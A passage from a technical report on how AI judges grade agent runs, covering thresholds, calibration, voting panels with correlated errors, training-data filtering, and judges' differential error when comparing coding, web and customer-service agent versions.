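| 0.5 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 0.69 | 100 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 180 | 120 | 20 | 0.75 | 140 | 500 |

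Each threshold is the best by one measure. Collot and colleagues recommend using the threshold that maximises J and choosing it on labelled data separate from the judge's test set. That threshold suits their purpose of comparing models, but it would be a poor choice for filtering training data, since 120 of the 300 runs it accepts are failures.

### Different judges at a threshold of 0.5

*To Jev or Not to Jev* shows that using the same threshold for every judge can hide a lot about their performance. It compares general-purpose models with decision models, which answer a question with a probability instead of text. The first decision model was Jev, from the company TypeSafe, and Kev-4B is a small open model with the same interface. The 292 runs from AgentRewardBench contain 92 successes and 200 failures. The error rates and costs below are calculated from the published precision and recall.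 The threshold is 0.5 in every row except the second.

| Judge | AUROC | False-success rate | False-failure rate | Cost if a false success counts four | Cost if a false failure counts four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.887 | 21.5% | 12% | 183 | 87 |
| Kev-4B, stricter threshold | 0.887 | 3% | 71% | 89 | 266 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.895 | 3.5% | 47% | 71 | 179 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 0.921 | 9.5% | 29% | 103 | 127 |
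| Haiku 5.5 | 0.874 | 2% | 65% | 76 | 244 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 0.907 | 8.5% | 37% | 102 | 153 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 0.918 | 7% | 35% | 88 | 142 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.933 | 3% | 46% | 66 | 174 |

Kev-4B passed 88% of the successful runs and Haiku 5.5 passed 35%, but their AUROCs are not significantly different. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from where the 0.5 threshold falls on each judge's ROC curve. Kev-4B had the highest F1 of the 18 judges in the test, which the paper attributes to its operating point rather than to better discrimination.

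Raising Kev-4B's threshold until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, about 81%, reduced its recall from 88% to 29%. GPT-5.6 had a recall of 65%. At the stricter threshold, Kev-4B passed six failed runs, the same number as Opus 5.5, but only 27 successful runs, compared with 50 for Opus. That is a large gap for two judges with AUROCs of 0.887 and 0.933. AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, including lenient ones that nobody would use to filter training data, so a judge with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at strict thresholds.

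The judges rank very differently depending on how the two kinds of error are weighted. When a false success counts four times as much as a false failure, Kev-4B at a threshold of 0.5 has a weighted error total of 183, twice the total from rejecting every run unread (92), and Opus 5.5 has the lowest total. When a false failure counts four times as much, Kev-4B has the lowest total and Haiku 5.5 does worse than passing every run (200). A fairer comparison would first set each judge's threshold to suit the weights, but the paper gives a second threshold only for Kev-4B.

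A poorly placed threshold can also make a judge useless for a task it can partly do. Kev-4B never gave a probability above 0.425 that an agent had caused a side effect. With a threshold of 0.5, it therefore flagged no side effects, although its AUROC for them was 0.617, slightly better than chance.

### Whether judges' probabilities are calibrated

The cost formula needs calibrated probabilities, and most evidence on calibration comes from judges that choose between two answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* measured the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency on such pairs and found a gap of 0.019 for Jev and between 0.038 and 0.087 for the general-purpose models.

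*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares asking a model for a probability with reading it from the probabilities the model assigns to its output words. On 490 pairs, the average error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for word probabilities. Both methods were overconfident at the top of the scale, where a cost-based threshold of 0.8 would lie. The first answer won 76% of the time when its stated chance of winning averaged 88%, and 61% of the time when the chance read from word probabilities averaged 98%.

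Good calibration on average may not hold for a particular set of runs. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev on detecting alignment failures and reports a calibration error of 0.047 when all the benchmarks are pooled. Within single benchmarks, the median error was 0.168, compared with 0.074 expected from chance. Jev still ranked the cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905, but its average probability differed from the true share of positive cases by a median of 12.5 percentage points.

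Agents with different success rates would cause the same problem. Suppose a judge is calibrated on runs of which half succeed, and it rates a run at 0.8, or odds of four to one. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the odds of success before seeing the run are one to four instead of one to one. The odds for the rated run therefore fall to one to one, so its real probability of success is 0.5. To accept only this agent's runs with a real probability of at least 0.8, the developer would have to raise the threshold to about 0.94. This calculation assumes that the judge's scores for successes, and for failures, are distributed the same way for both agents. In *Just Ask Jev*, a standard method of estimating such a shift in success rate without labels made the results worse.

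### Fixed cut-offs and coarse scales

Some judges use so few distinct scores that there is little choice of threshold. Mohammadi found that a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B used only four confidence values and gave 0.90 in 89% of cases, which no threshold can separate. Lù and colleagues kept NNetNav's original cut-off of 4 out of 5, although they ran NNetNav on a newer model. The only stricter option is to require a 5.

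Coarse scales can also lower the curve itself. In another test in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, general-purpose models scored 16 answers to each question. On a scale from 1 to 6, an average of 10 to 15 answers shared the top score, and the judges told correct answers from incorrect ones 51–68% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 100, this rose to 72–91%.

The share of failed runs above a fixed cut-off also varies between samples. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had AI judges rate customer-service runs from 1 to 7. In their main set, 20% of the runs that scored at least 5 had failed. In a smaller sample with a higher overall failure rate, 48% had. If the judges' error rates had stayed the same, the lower success rate would have raised the figure only to about 33%, so the judges were also worse at separating successful runs from failed ones in the smaller sample. Runs with higher scores did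 succeed more often, but Bodhwani and colleagues treat the scores as a ranking, not as calibrated probabilities.

### How many labels a threshold needs

A few labels can correct a badly placed threshold. In *Just Ask Jev*, the median F1 was 0.706 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.793 with a threshold fitted on ten labels and 0.822 with one chosen by cross-validation. Most of the gain came from four benchmarks where Jev ranked cases well but scored them too low.

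Finer adjustments need more labelled data. *To Jev or Not to Jev* chose one threshold using 78 labelled items that happened to be easier than the others, and that threshold performed badly on the rest. The paper concludes that a few hundred labelled items from the target data are necessary.

A developer can label fewer runs by choosing those with scores near the proposed threshold, because the cost formula depends only on how often those runs succeed. With about 100 labels, the developer could estimate a success rate of 80% to within eight percentage points. But these labels would misrepresent the judge's overall error rates because they come mostly from borderline cases.

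### Replacing the model inside a judge

A stronger model might give a better curve. Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in the WebVoyager evaluator and o4-mini in WebJudge with GPT-5.2, leaving the prompts and screenshot selection unchanged.

| Judge | Runs | False successes, before | False successes, after | False failures, before | False failures, after | J, before | J, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
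| WebVoyager evaluator | In-house | 45% | 10% | 24% | 44% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| WebVoyager evaluator | Browserbase | 60% | 28% | 12% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| WebJudge | In-house | 22% | 7% | 33% | 57% | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | Browserbase | 40% | 26% | 12% | 29% | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The newer model, GPT-5.2, made both judges stricter but never reduced both false successes and false failures. On the in-house runs, the WebVoyager evaluator's false-success rate fell 35 points, while its recall fell only 20. WebJudge lost more recall than it gained in specificity. All four pairs of points could lie on a single ROC curve, so these results don't show that GPT-5.2 is better at telling successes from failures. The changes in false failures on the Browserbase runs also amount to only about one run for the WebVoyager evaluator and three for WebJudge.

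The evidence that the judging procedure matters is clearer. On the in-house runs, the Universal Verifier, which splits judging into many small steps, had fewer false successes and fewer false failures than either of the other judges running on the same model. On the Browserbase runs, it had far fewer false successes, but the WebVoyager evaluator had fewer false failures.

Rosset and colleagues also kept a rubric written by GPT-5.2 and changed only the model that scored the in-house runs against it.

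| Scoring model | False-success rate | False-failure rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 14% | 0.52 |
| o4-mini | 7% | 25% | 0.68 |
| o3 | 7% | 20% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 3% | 24% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12% | 14% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 28% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 26% | 0.71 |

Here a newer model does improve the curve. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 both marked 14% of the successful runs as failures, but GPT-4o passed almost three times as many failed runs. From o3 onwards, J barely changes and the models differ mainly in strictness, which doesn't rise steadily with newer releases. GPT-5.1 made about 18 errors and GPT-5.2 about 23, so GPT-5.1 is the better choice if both kinds of error are equally bad. If each false success counts as four errors, GPT-5.2 is better, with a weighted total of 23 against 39.

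The false-success rate depended more on which model did the scoring than on which model wrote the rubric. Changing the scorer shifted the rate by up to 34 percentage points. When each model scored against its own rubric instead of GPT-5.2's, the largest change was for o4-mini, whose rate rose from 7% to 15%.

### Strict and lenient prompts

The wording of a prompt can make a judge stricter or more lenient, as a threshold does, even when the judge returns no score. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four models a strict and then a lenient rubric for judging whether behaviour was safe. Switching to the lenient rubric changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model, and at least 99% of those changes were from unsafe to safe. Verdicts on ambiguous cases changed more often, but 30–68% of verdicts on clear cases changed too, so rewording a prompt is an imprecise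 way to set a threshold. The effect may be smaller for task completion, where the task itself limits what can count as success.

Some false failures come from the prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists four causes of false failures, one of which is criteria stricter than the benchmark's definition of success. The other three are relying too much on the last screenshot, changes that don't show on the screen, and a lack of visible confirmation for actions such as deleting a file. A more lenient prompt might turn these failures into passes, but it would probably also pass agents that never deleted the file.

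Rewording the prompt helps little if the judge already ranks runs poorly. None of the prompts Advani tested for detecting untrue completion claims raised the AUROC above 0.65. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.65 limits J to about 0.21 at any threshold.

More specific instructions can work better. The AI agent that revised the Universal Verifier's prompts and code was not allowed to raise the verifier's false-success rate, which was already near zero, so it could improve the verifier only by reducing false failures. One change corrected more than ten false failures by instructing the verifier to judge whether a reasonable user would call the output useful and by listing trivial faults to ignore. The most effective change, made in the code, required the verifier to name a specific critical problem before failing a run that had earned at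 least 95% of the rubric's points.

The search results are noisy. With identical prompts, the verifier's kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71. The system rejected one set of changes because kappa had fallen, then accepted them two rounds later, after rerunning the unchanged prompts showed that an earlier high score had been luck. Starting from blank prompts, the agent reached a kappa of about 0.55 in roughly a day, while a human expert reached about 0.7 in three weeks. All these scores come from the 140 runs that guided the changes, so they probably overstate performance on new runs.

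### Letting the judge abstain

A developer can also send uncertain runs to a person, using the cost formula to choose which ones. Suppose a false failure costs 1, a false success costs 4 and a human check costs 0.5. If p is the probability that the run succeeded, passing the run costs less on average than checking it when p is above 0.875, and failing it costs less when p is below 0.5. Between those values, a human check costs the least.

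*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets the limits differently, for judges that grade answers to questions. It uses human labels to find an uncertainty threshold that keeps the error rate among the verdicts below a chosen level. The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the new ones. It also limits false successes and false failures together, not separately, which would be a weakness for agents that rarely succeed. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, a judge could meet a 5% limit by marking every run as a failure.

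Another option is to pass uncertain cases to a stronger model. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, pplx-decider judged pairs of answers on a test of instruction following, and the 17% of pairs with the lowest confidence went to Opus 5.5. The combination matched Opus alone at 91.7% accuracy, for about a fifth of the cost. With the weaker Kev-4B as the first judge, 80% of the pairs had to go to Opus to reach 91.0% accuracy.

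Judges can also abstain when comparing agents. Bodhwani and colleagues looked at 87 pairs of agents whose true success rates differed by less than ten points. Their main judge preferred the worse agent in 27 of them, or 31%. When they let it abstain on any pair whose score gap was within sampling noise, the share of wrong choices fell to 14.8%, but it ranked only 31–49% of the pairs, depending on the threshold. At the lower end of that range, it would have ranked 23 pairs correctly and four wrongly. It would have left the other 60 undecided, avoiding 23 wrong choices but giving up 37 right ones.

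## Experiments with several judges voting

A developer can also give the same run to several judges and combine their verdicts. Suppose three judges each pass 80% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones, and their mistakes are independent, so when one judge is wrong about a run, the others are no more likely to be wrong. The result then depends on how many judges must pass a run for it to count as a success. The last column assumes an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

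| Rule for passing a run | Recall | False-success rate | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 50% |
| Any of the three passes it | 99.2% | 48.8% | 0.50 | 34% |
| At least two pass it | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0.79 | 68% |
| All three pass it | 51.2% | 0.8% | 0.50 | 94% |

A majority vote passes a successful run if all three judges are right (0.8³, or 51.2%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%). The number of pass votes is a score from 0 to 3, and the voting rule sets the threshold, much like the cut-off for a single judge. Only the majority vote reduces both errors, because the judges make different mistakes. If they all made the same mistakes, every rule would give the same verdicts as a single judge.

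Majority voting also requires judges that are right more often than wrong on both successful and failed runs. On the hard subset of *OSReward*, GPT-4o marked 83% of the failed runs as successful. A majority vote of three judges with that error rate would mark 92% of them as successful, even if the judges' mistakes were independent.

### Votes on agent runs

On the full *OSReward* set, Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of the three most accurate judges was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, at several times the cost. If the three had made independent mistakes at their published rates, the vote would have reached about 97% accuracy, a gain of seven points, so the judges evidently get many of the same runs wrong.

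The team also reports a kappa of about 0.71 between pairs of top judges. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes, because accurate judges agree whenever they are both right. Two judges with the error rates of the top three would have a kappa of about 0.63 even if their mistakes were independent.

At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs, but this doesn't show that a better way of combining verdicts would gain much, because it is hard to know which judge to believe on a given run. A pool with one judge that always passes runs and one that always fails them would score 100% on this measure. Qwen3-VL-30B, which passed nearly every success, and GPT-5.2, which rejected 92% of failures, would together reach at least 95%.

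Averaging judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone when Bodhwani and colleagues compared customer-service agents with similar success rates. The average of four judges' scores ranked the worse agent higher in 27 of 87 close pairs, the same number as the best judge. The researchers tried 21 signals, including weighted averages, and none beat the best judge.

They explain this by saying that the judges get the same pairs wrong, but their counts show that the mistakes overlap only partly. At least one of five signals, including three single judges, ranked 60 of the pairs wrongly. All five were wrong on only 4 pairs, and exactly one was wrong on 22. If the mistakes were independent, about 76 pairs would have had at least one wrong ranking, and probably none would have had five. Noise in the reference may explain some of the remaining error. Most agents' measured success rates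 have a standard error of three or four points, which is enough to put two similar agents in the wrong order, and no combination of judges can correct that.

Li found that combining judges helped on one benchmark but not on another. On tau-bench, four judges graded 1,240 conversations by two agents, one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on GPT-4o. GPT-5 mini passed 57% of the failed conversations, while GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the successful ones. GPT-6 Sol was biased towards the GPT-4o agent and the other three judges towards the Claude agent, so their biases partly cancelled out.

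The four judges split two against two on 27% of the conversations. When Li counted these ties as failures, the measured gap between the agents was wrong by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 0.5 points on retail tasks. Counting ties as passes exaggerated the retail gap by 8.3 points. The judges split on 31% of the Claude agent's conversations but only 23% of the GPT-4o agent's, so turning ties into passes raised the Claude agent's score by about eight points more than the GPT-4o agent's. Averaging the judges' stated probabilities avoided ties and gave errors of 1.1 points on airline tasks and 0.7 points on retail tasks. Li added this analysis after seeing the tau-bench results, so the best rule for ties here may not be the best elsewhere.

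On SWE-bench, the three judges were biased in the same direction, and voting didn't remove the bias. Across 20 pairs of agent versions, the majority vote misjudged the difference in success rate by 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 3.8 for a single judge. Averaging the judges' probabilities reduced the error to 3.0 points but left a detectable bias. Even if the judges had made independent mistakes, with average false-success rates of 37% to 61%, their majority vote would still have passed about 53% of failed patches.

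### How many independent votes a panel contains

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in the automatic graders used for reinforcement learning, reports that the votes of nine leading judges count for about as much as two independent votes. The figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested judges on language tasks instead of agent runs. In the main test, nine models from seven companies decided whether a statement followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

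For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their mistakes, φ, which is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. The average was 0.39. The effective number of votes from k judges is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would be as noisy as that of k correlated votes. For five of Kohli's judges, this number is almost 2, and for nine it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1 / φ, here about 2.6, so adding more judges of the same kind soon adds little.

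The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 points. That comparison slightly favors the single judge, because a developer needs labelled data to find out which judge is best. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their disagreements, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation between the judges. Gupta and Joshi point out that another study had more success with a method designed for correlated judges.

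Kohli's correlation may be higher than the correlation among judges grading agent runs with clear outcomes. The datasets contain many ambiguous items on which people disagree, and several judges may choose the same reasonable minority reading. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling e-commerce data, estimates that 21 judge configurations supplied about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any of its members. The number of effective votes measures how much averaging reduces noise, but the gain in accuracy also depends on how good the judges are and how much they differ in quality. If one judge is much better than the rest, weaker judges can outvote it. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised the panel's accuracy by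 1.3 points.

The studies disagree about whether judges from different companies make more varied mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's panel, it was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. Sun and colleagues found almost no difference in agreement on agent runs, with kappas of 0.73 within families and 0.71 between them. A developer would have to measure how much the judges' mistakes overlap on labelled runs, because which companies the judges come from is a poor guide to it.

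### Unanimity and vetoes

Some voting rules deliberately accept more of one error to reduce the other. A developer who fears false successes can count a run as successful only if every judge passes it. The unanimous prompt ensemble in *CUARewardBench* applies this rule to verdicts from different prompts. Varying the prompt is easy, but the high correlation within model families in *SynthAVE* suggests that it adds less independent evidence than using a different model would.

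A less strict rule rejects a run only if at least two judges object. This suits lenient judges because they rarely fail a successful run, so even two objections are strong evidence of a problem. Suppose five judges each pass 97% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, which are roughly GPT-4o's rates on the full *OSReward* set. The table compares independent mistakes with mistakes correlated at 0.39. In the correlated case, all five judges are assumed to give the same verdict on 39% of runs and vote independently on the rest.

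| Rule for rejecting a run | Recall, independent | False-success rate, independent | Recall, correlated | False-success rate, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three judges object | 99.97% | 16% | 99% | 22% |
| At least two object | 99% | 3% | 98% | 14% |
| At least one objects | 86% | 0.2% | 90% | 12% |

A single-judge veto almost eliminates false successes when the judges make independent mistakes, but when their mistakes are correlated, no veto can stop the failed runs that all five judges pass. With correlated mistakes, requiring one objection instead of two reduces false successes by only about two more percentage points and lowers recall by eight, so requiring two objections is better for most purposes.

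The tau-bench rule that counted ties as failures also worked as a veto, because any two of the four judges could fail a conversation. It gave smaller errors in the comparison than counting ties as passes, but GPT-6 Sol rejected so many successful conversations that an objection from one other judge was often enough to fail one. If one judge on a panel is much stricter than the others, a rule that lets any single judge veto mostly reproduces that judge's false failures.

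### Keeping only the runs on which judges agree

A developer building training data can discard the runs on which judges disagree. Sun and colleagues did this to train their own judge, OS-Shepherd. They collected about 320,000 verdicts from strong judges, varying the model and the number of screenshots. They kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. This filter kept 70,000 runs, about 85% of the total, and discarded roughly 12,000.

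Labels are more accurate when the judges agree. Kohli's nine judges were right on 91% of the items on which they were unanimous and 63% of the others. If their mistakes had been independent, almost every unanimous answer would have been right, but 29 of 319 were wrong. A filter that keeps only unanimous verdicts also keeps the false successes that every judge accepts, and a model trained on those labels can learn the same mistake. A high share of retained runs doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because judges that share mistakes also agree more often.

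Discarding runs on which the judges disagree wastes the computing time spent producing and judging them, and it also changes the mix of runs that remain. Lenient judges agree on most successes but often disagree about failures, so the filter removes mainly failures. If three independent judges each pass 97% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, and an agent succeeds in 200 of 1,000 runs, keeping only unanimous verdicts discards about 17 successes and 504 failures. This raises the share of real successes from 20% to 38%. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by deliberately collecting extra failed runs and balancing the final mix. But the filter still tends to remove the less obvious failures, which are the ones a new judge most needs to train on.

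The second stage of OS-Shepherd's training partly addressed this by using cases the model found difficult. It used about 3,100 runs, mainly ones on which the model's most likely verdict was wrong but some of its sampled verdicts were right. The strong judges had still agreed on these runs, so the training data left out runs on which they disagreed.

A benchmark can't discard runs in this way without changing what it measures. In the same example, the unanimous verdicts would give the agent a success rate of 43%, the same as one of the judges would give alone and more than twice the true rate. For training data, a developer could give disputed runs a label that reflects how the judges split, which Sun and colleagues suggest but leave to future work. Human labels would be better, but at the pace of the *OSReward* annotation, labelling 12,000 discarded runs would take more than 9,000 hours.

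## Comparisons of agents under the same judge

A developer can compare a new version of an agent with the old one by having the same judge grade both. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the measured difference in success rates is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, so the better version still scores higher, apart from chance. If the error rates depend on which agent produced the run, which is called differential error, the judge can show a difference between equally good agents or score the worse one higher.

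### How a comparison can reverse

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li separates these two effects. The comparison error is the judged difference between the new and old versions minus the true difference:

comparison error = δ − (1 − J) × true difference

J is the judge's J on the old version, and the second term is the shrinkage. The first term, δ, is the effect of differential error:

δ = change in recall × new success rate + change in false-success rate × new failure rate

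Suppose the old version succeeds on 50% of tasks and the new one on 46%. The judge passes 80% of both versions' successes, but it passes 10% of the old version's failures and 20% of the new version's. The measured success rates are therefore 45% and 47.6%, so the new version appears 2.6 points better when it is actually 4 points worse. Recall is the same for both versions, so δ is the 10-point increase in the share of failures passed, multiplied by the new version's 54% failure rate, or 5.4 points. The shrinkage term is 0.3 × (−4), or −1.2 points. Subtracting the shrinkage term from δ gives a comparison error of 6.6 points, which is the difference between the measured change of +2.6 and the true change of −4.

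The order reverses when δ favours the worse version and is larger than J times the true difference. In this example, a δ of more than 2.8 points would have reversed it. If the versions had been 20 points apart, δ would have had to exceed 14 points, so close comparisons are the easiest to reverse.

A judge can make more errors on one agent than another even when the agents' names are hidden, because agents produce different kinds of runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges had a recall of 84–88% on the shortest third of runs and 18–48% on the longest third. An agent that takes more steps to reach the same result could therefore get a lower score. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis or claim that length itself causes the drop.

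### Task mix and agent-specific error

A judge that treats all agents alike on every task can still distort a comparison, because some tasks are harder to judge than others. Suppose a new version solves 10 of 100 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 6 that the old one solved, so it is 4 points better. If the judge's J is 0.4 on the ten tasks gained and 0.8 on the six lost, the expected judged difference is (10 × 0.4 − 6 × 0.8) / 100, or −0.8 points. The old version scores higher on average only because the tasks gained are harder to judge than the tasks lost.

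Li splits the comparison error into a task-mix part and an agent-specific part. The method predicts each version's score from how often the judge passed other agents' runs on the same task with the same outcome. The error in the predicted scores is the task-mix part, which includes ordinary shrinkage, and the rest is agent-specific. The split needs many agents that attempted the same tasks, and it can't show which features of an agent's runs affect the judge.

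### Thirty-five coding agents

In September 2026, Li had three judges grade patches from 35 versions of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent that developers have run with many models. Each version had attempted the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and their success rates, as measured by the tests, ranged from 20% to 78%. The judges saw the issue and the patch, but not the tests or the agent's name. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts before the end, so Li reports its results separately.

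| Judge | Median false-success rate | Range across agents | Median false-failure rate | Correlation of ability with false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 7.5–95% | 10% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 9.5–90% | 13% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 2–69% | 22% | 0.87 |

For the last column, Li calculated how much more often the judge passed an agent's failed patches than other agents' failed patches for the same issues, and correlated this difference with the agent's success rate. The average rank correlation was 0.82. By the same measure, the judges were 21–26 points more lenient towards failures by the stronger half of the agents than by the weaker half. Recall also rose with ability, but by less, so the judges were worse at telling a strong agent's successes from its failures than a weak agent's. When Li shuffled the verdicts among patches with the same issue and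 outcome, the correlation disappeared, so it does not come from strong and weak agents failing on different issues.

Wrong labels explain little of the correlation, unless the GPT-5.5 adjudicator missed them mainly among strong agents' patches. They could produce a similar pattern, because a strong agent's recorded failures contain more real successes. But when the adjudicator reviewed recorded failures that the judge had accepted, it disputed the labels about as often for weak agents as for strong ones.

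### Decisions about upgrades

Before collecting the verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, most of them model upgrades, which gave 60 comparisons across three judges. Li detected differential error in 32 of the 60 (53%), compared with about 1% for a simulated judge whose errors depended only on the task and the outcome. The agent-specific part of the error averaged 6.4 points in size and the task-mix part 3.5 points. The two parts often had opposite signs and partly cancelled, so the total error averaged 3.8 points in size.

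The judges tended to exaggerate progress. The average new version was about six points better than its predecessor according to the tests, but nearly nine points better according to the judges. Shrinkage alone would have reduced the measured gain to about two points, because the judges' J was only around 0.3, but differential error added almost seven.

Li counted an upgrade as established if the 95% interval for the difference in success rate lay above zero. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's grades met this criterion but the test results did not. For example, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a new version of the agent software and a higher-effort setting changed its success rate on the tests by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. The gain was 8.0 points when GPT-5 mini was the judge and 9.6 points when GPT-6 Sol was, and both intervals lay above zero. In three other comparisons,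 the test results established an improvement but the judge's grades did not.

The eight declared upgrades may still be real, since the tests gave a positive estimate for six of them, but the judges' results overstated the certainty. The total of 11 disagreements is not alarming. Shrinkage hides real improvements, so even a judge with the same accuracy and no agent-specific error would have disagreed with the tests in about a third of the comparisons. No judge showed a significant decline where the tests showed a significant improvement.

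The judges did much better at ordering all 35 agents. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.71–0.79 with the ranking from the tests, so they put roughly 86–90% of all pairs in the right order. Most of those pairs differ widely in success rate, whereas half of the 20 upgrades changed it by less than five points.

### The pattern in other agents

Li then had the judges grade eight configurations of OpenHands, a different coding agent, on the same 250 issues. The average correlation between ability and false acceptance was 0.94. The judges accepted failures from the four strongest configurations 18–28 points more often than failures from the four weakest. Only 4 of the 40,320 possible orderings of the eight configurations would give an association at least this strong. Li designed this test after seeing the first results but before reading the new verdicts.

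The follow-up shows that the pattern isn't limited to mini-SWE-agent. But both studies used the same 250 issues, so the pattern may not hold on others, and any flaws in the tests for these issues would affect both studies. The OpenHands configurations differ in their models, dates and computing budgets as well as in ability.

AgentRewardBench, which covers four web agents, provides similar but weaker evidence. Li reanalysed the verdicts of 14 AI judges and the benchmarks' own rules. All 15 graders were more lenient towards the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, than towards other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 points on average. They were all stricter towards the failures of Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, by 6.7 points on average. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, and only 5 of the 14 AI judges showed reliable differential error when analysed individually.

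The practical effect on AgentRewardBench was mild. A judge that is lenient towards the strongest agent and strict towards the weakest widens the measured gap between them, which offsets some of the shrinkage in that gap. In 27 of 90 comparisons, the judge missed a significant difference that the expert labels showed, and in two it found a significant difference that the labels did not show. It ranked the agents in the wrong order in only four comparisons, and none of those reversals was statistically significant.

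### Failures on tasks that other agents solved

In the web data, the AI judges passed 12% of failed runs on tasks that no other agent had solved, but 23–26% of those on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. A plausible explanation is that failures on solvable tasks are often near misses that look like successes. Li registered a prediction of the same pattern for coding before reading the SWE-bench verdicts.

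On SWE-bench the relationship was reversed. The fitted rate of false acceptance was 38 to 48 percentage points lower on issues that all the other agents solved than on issues that none of them solved. After adjusting for differences between agents and software projects, it was still 20 to 24 points lower. On tau-bench, Li found no detectable relationship. The web result is also less certain than it looks, because after similar adjustments the slope was distinguishable from zero for only 4 of the 15 graders.

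Flawed tests, like those OpenAI's engineers found, may explain part of the coding result. If most agents fail an issue because of its tests, some of the patches marked as failures are good, and the judges are correct to pass them.

Judge errors distort comparisons differently on coding and web tasks. A strong coding agent fails mostly on issues that few other agents solve, and the judges pass failures most often on those issues. So task mix and agent-specific error both raise its false-success rate, which helps to explain the wide ranges in the table. On the web tasks, weaker agents fail more of the tasks that others solve, so task mix raises their false-success rates and counteracts the agent-specific error. A correction for task difficulty that has the right sign on one benchmark may therefore have the wrong sign on another.

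### A judge that preferred the weaker agent

The clearest reversal comes from Li's test of the Claude and GPT-4o agents on tau-bench. On retail tasks, the check of the final database gave Claude a success rate of 71% and GPT-4o 62%. GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1. The other three judges ranked Claude higher but overestimated its lead, at 11 to 21 points.

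GPT-6 Sol's explanations point to the Claude agent's habit of calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which the company policy in tau-bench forbids. Claude did this in every conversation, and about seven times in each successful retail one. Only 43% of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations contained any such turn. The database check doesn't test for this rule, but the judge was prompted to check whether the agent had followed the policy. The judge failed one conversation for mixing messages with tool calls, even though it wrote that the agent had made all three requested changes correctly.

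The judge rejected 350 (about 90%) of Claude's successful conversations and 236 (about 68%) of GPT-4o's. It cited the rule in nearly a third of its explanations for the 350 rejections and in none for the 236. If it had passed those roughly 110 conversations, it would have rejected about 61% of Claude's successes, a smaller share than GPT-4o's 68%. The rule could therefore account for all of the bias against Claude's successes. But some of those explanations may also mention other faults, and the reasons a judge gives may not be what determined its verdict.

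GPT-6 Sol gave a higher score to the agent that did worse on the database check, but it's debatable whether this was a mistake. The strict verdicts might be closer to the truth for a company that cares about its policy. If the judge and the reference label define success differently, and the agents differ in the behavior that the definitions treat differently, the judge's error rates will differ between agents, which is called differential error. Error rates measured on one of these agents would then be useless for correcting the other's score.

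### Close pairs and distant pairs

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani and colleagues tested comparisons across a much wider range of agents. They ran 14 models from six providers, most at two randomness settings, which gave 25 agents after exclusions. Each agent served simulated customers on the retail and airline tasks of tau2-bench. The researchers ranked the agents by their average score from the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8.

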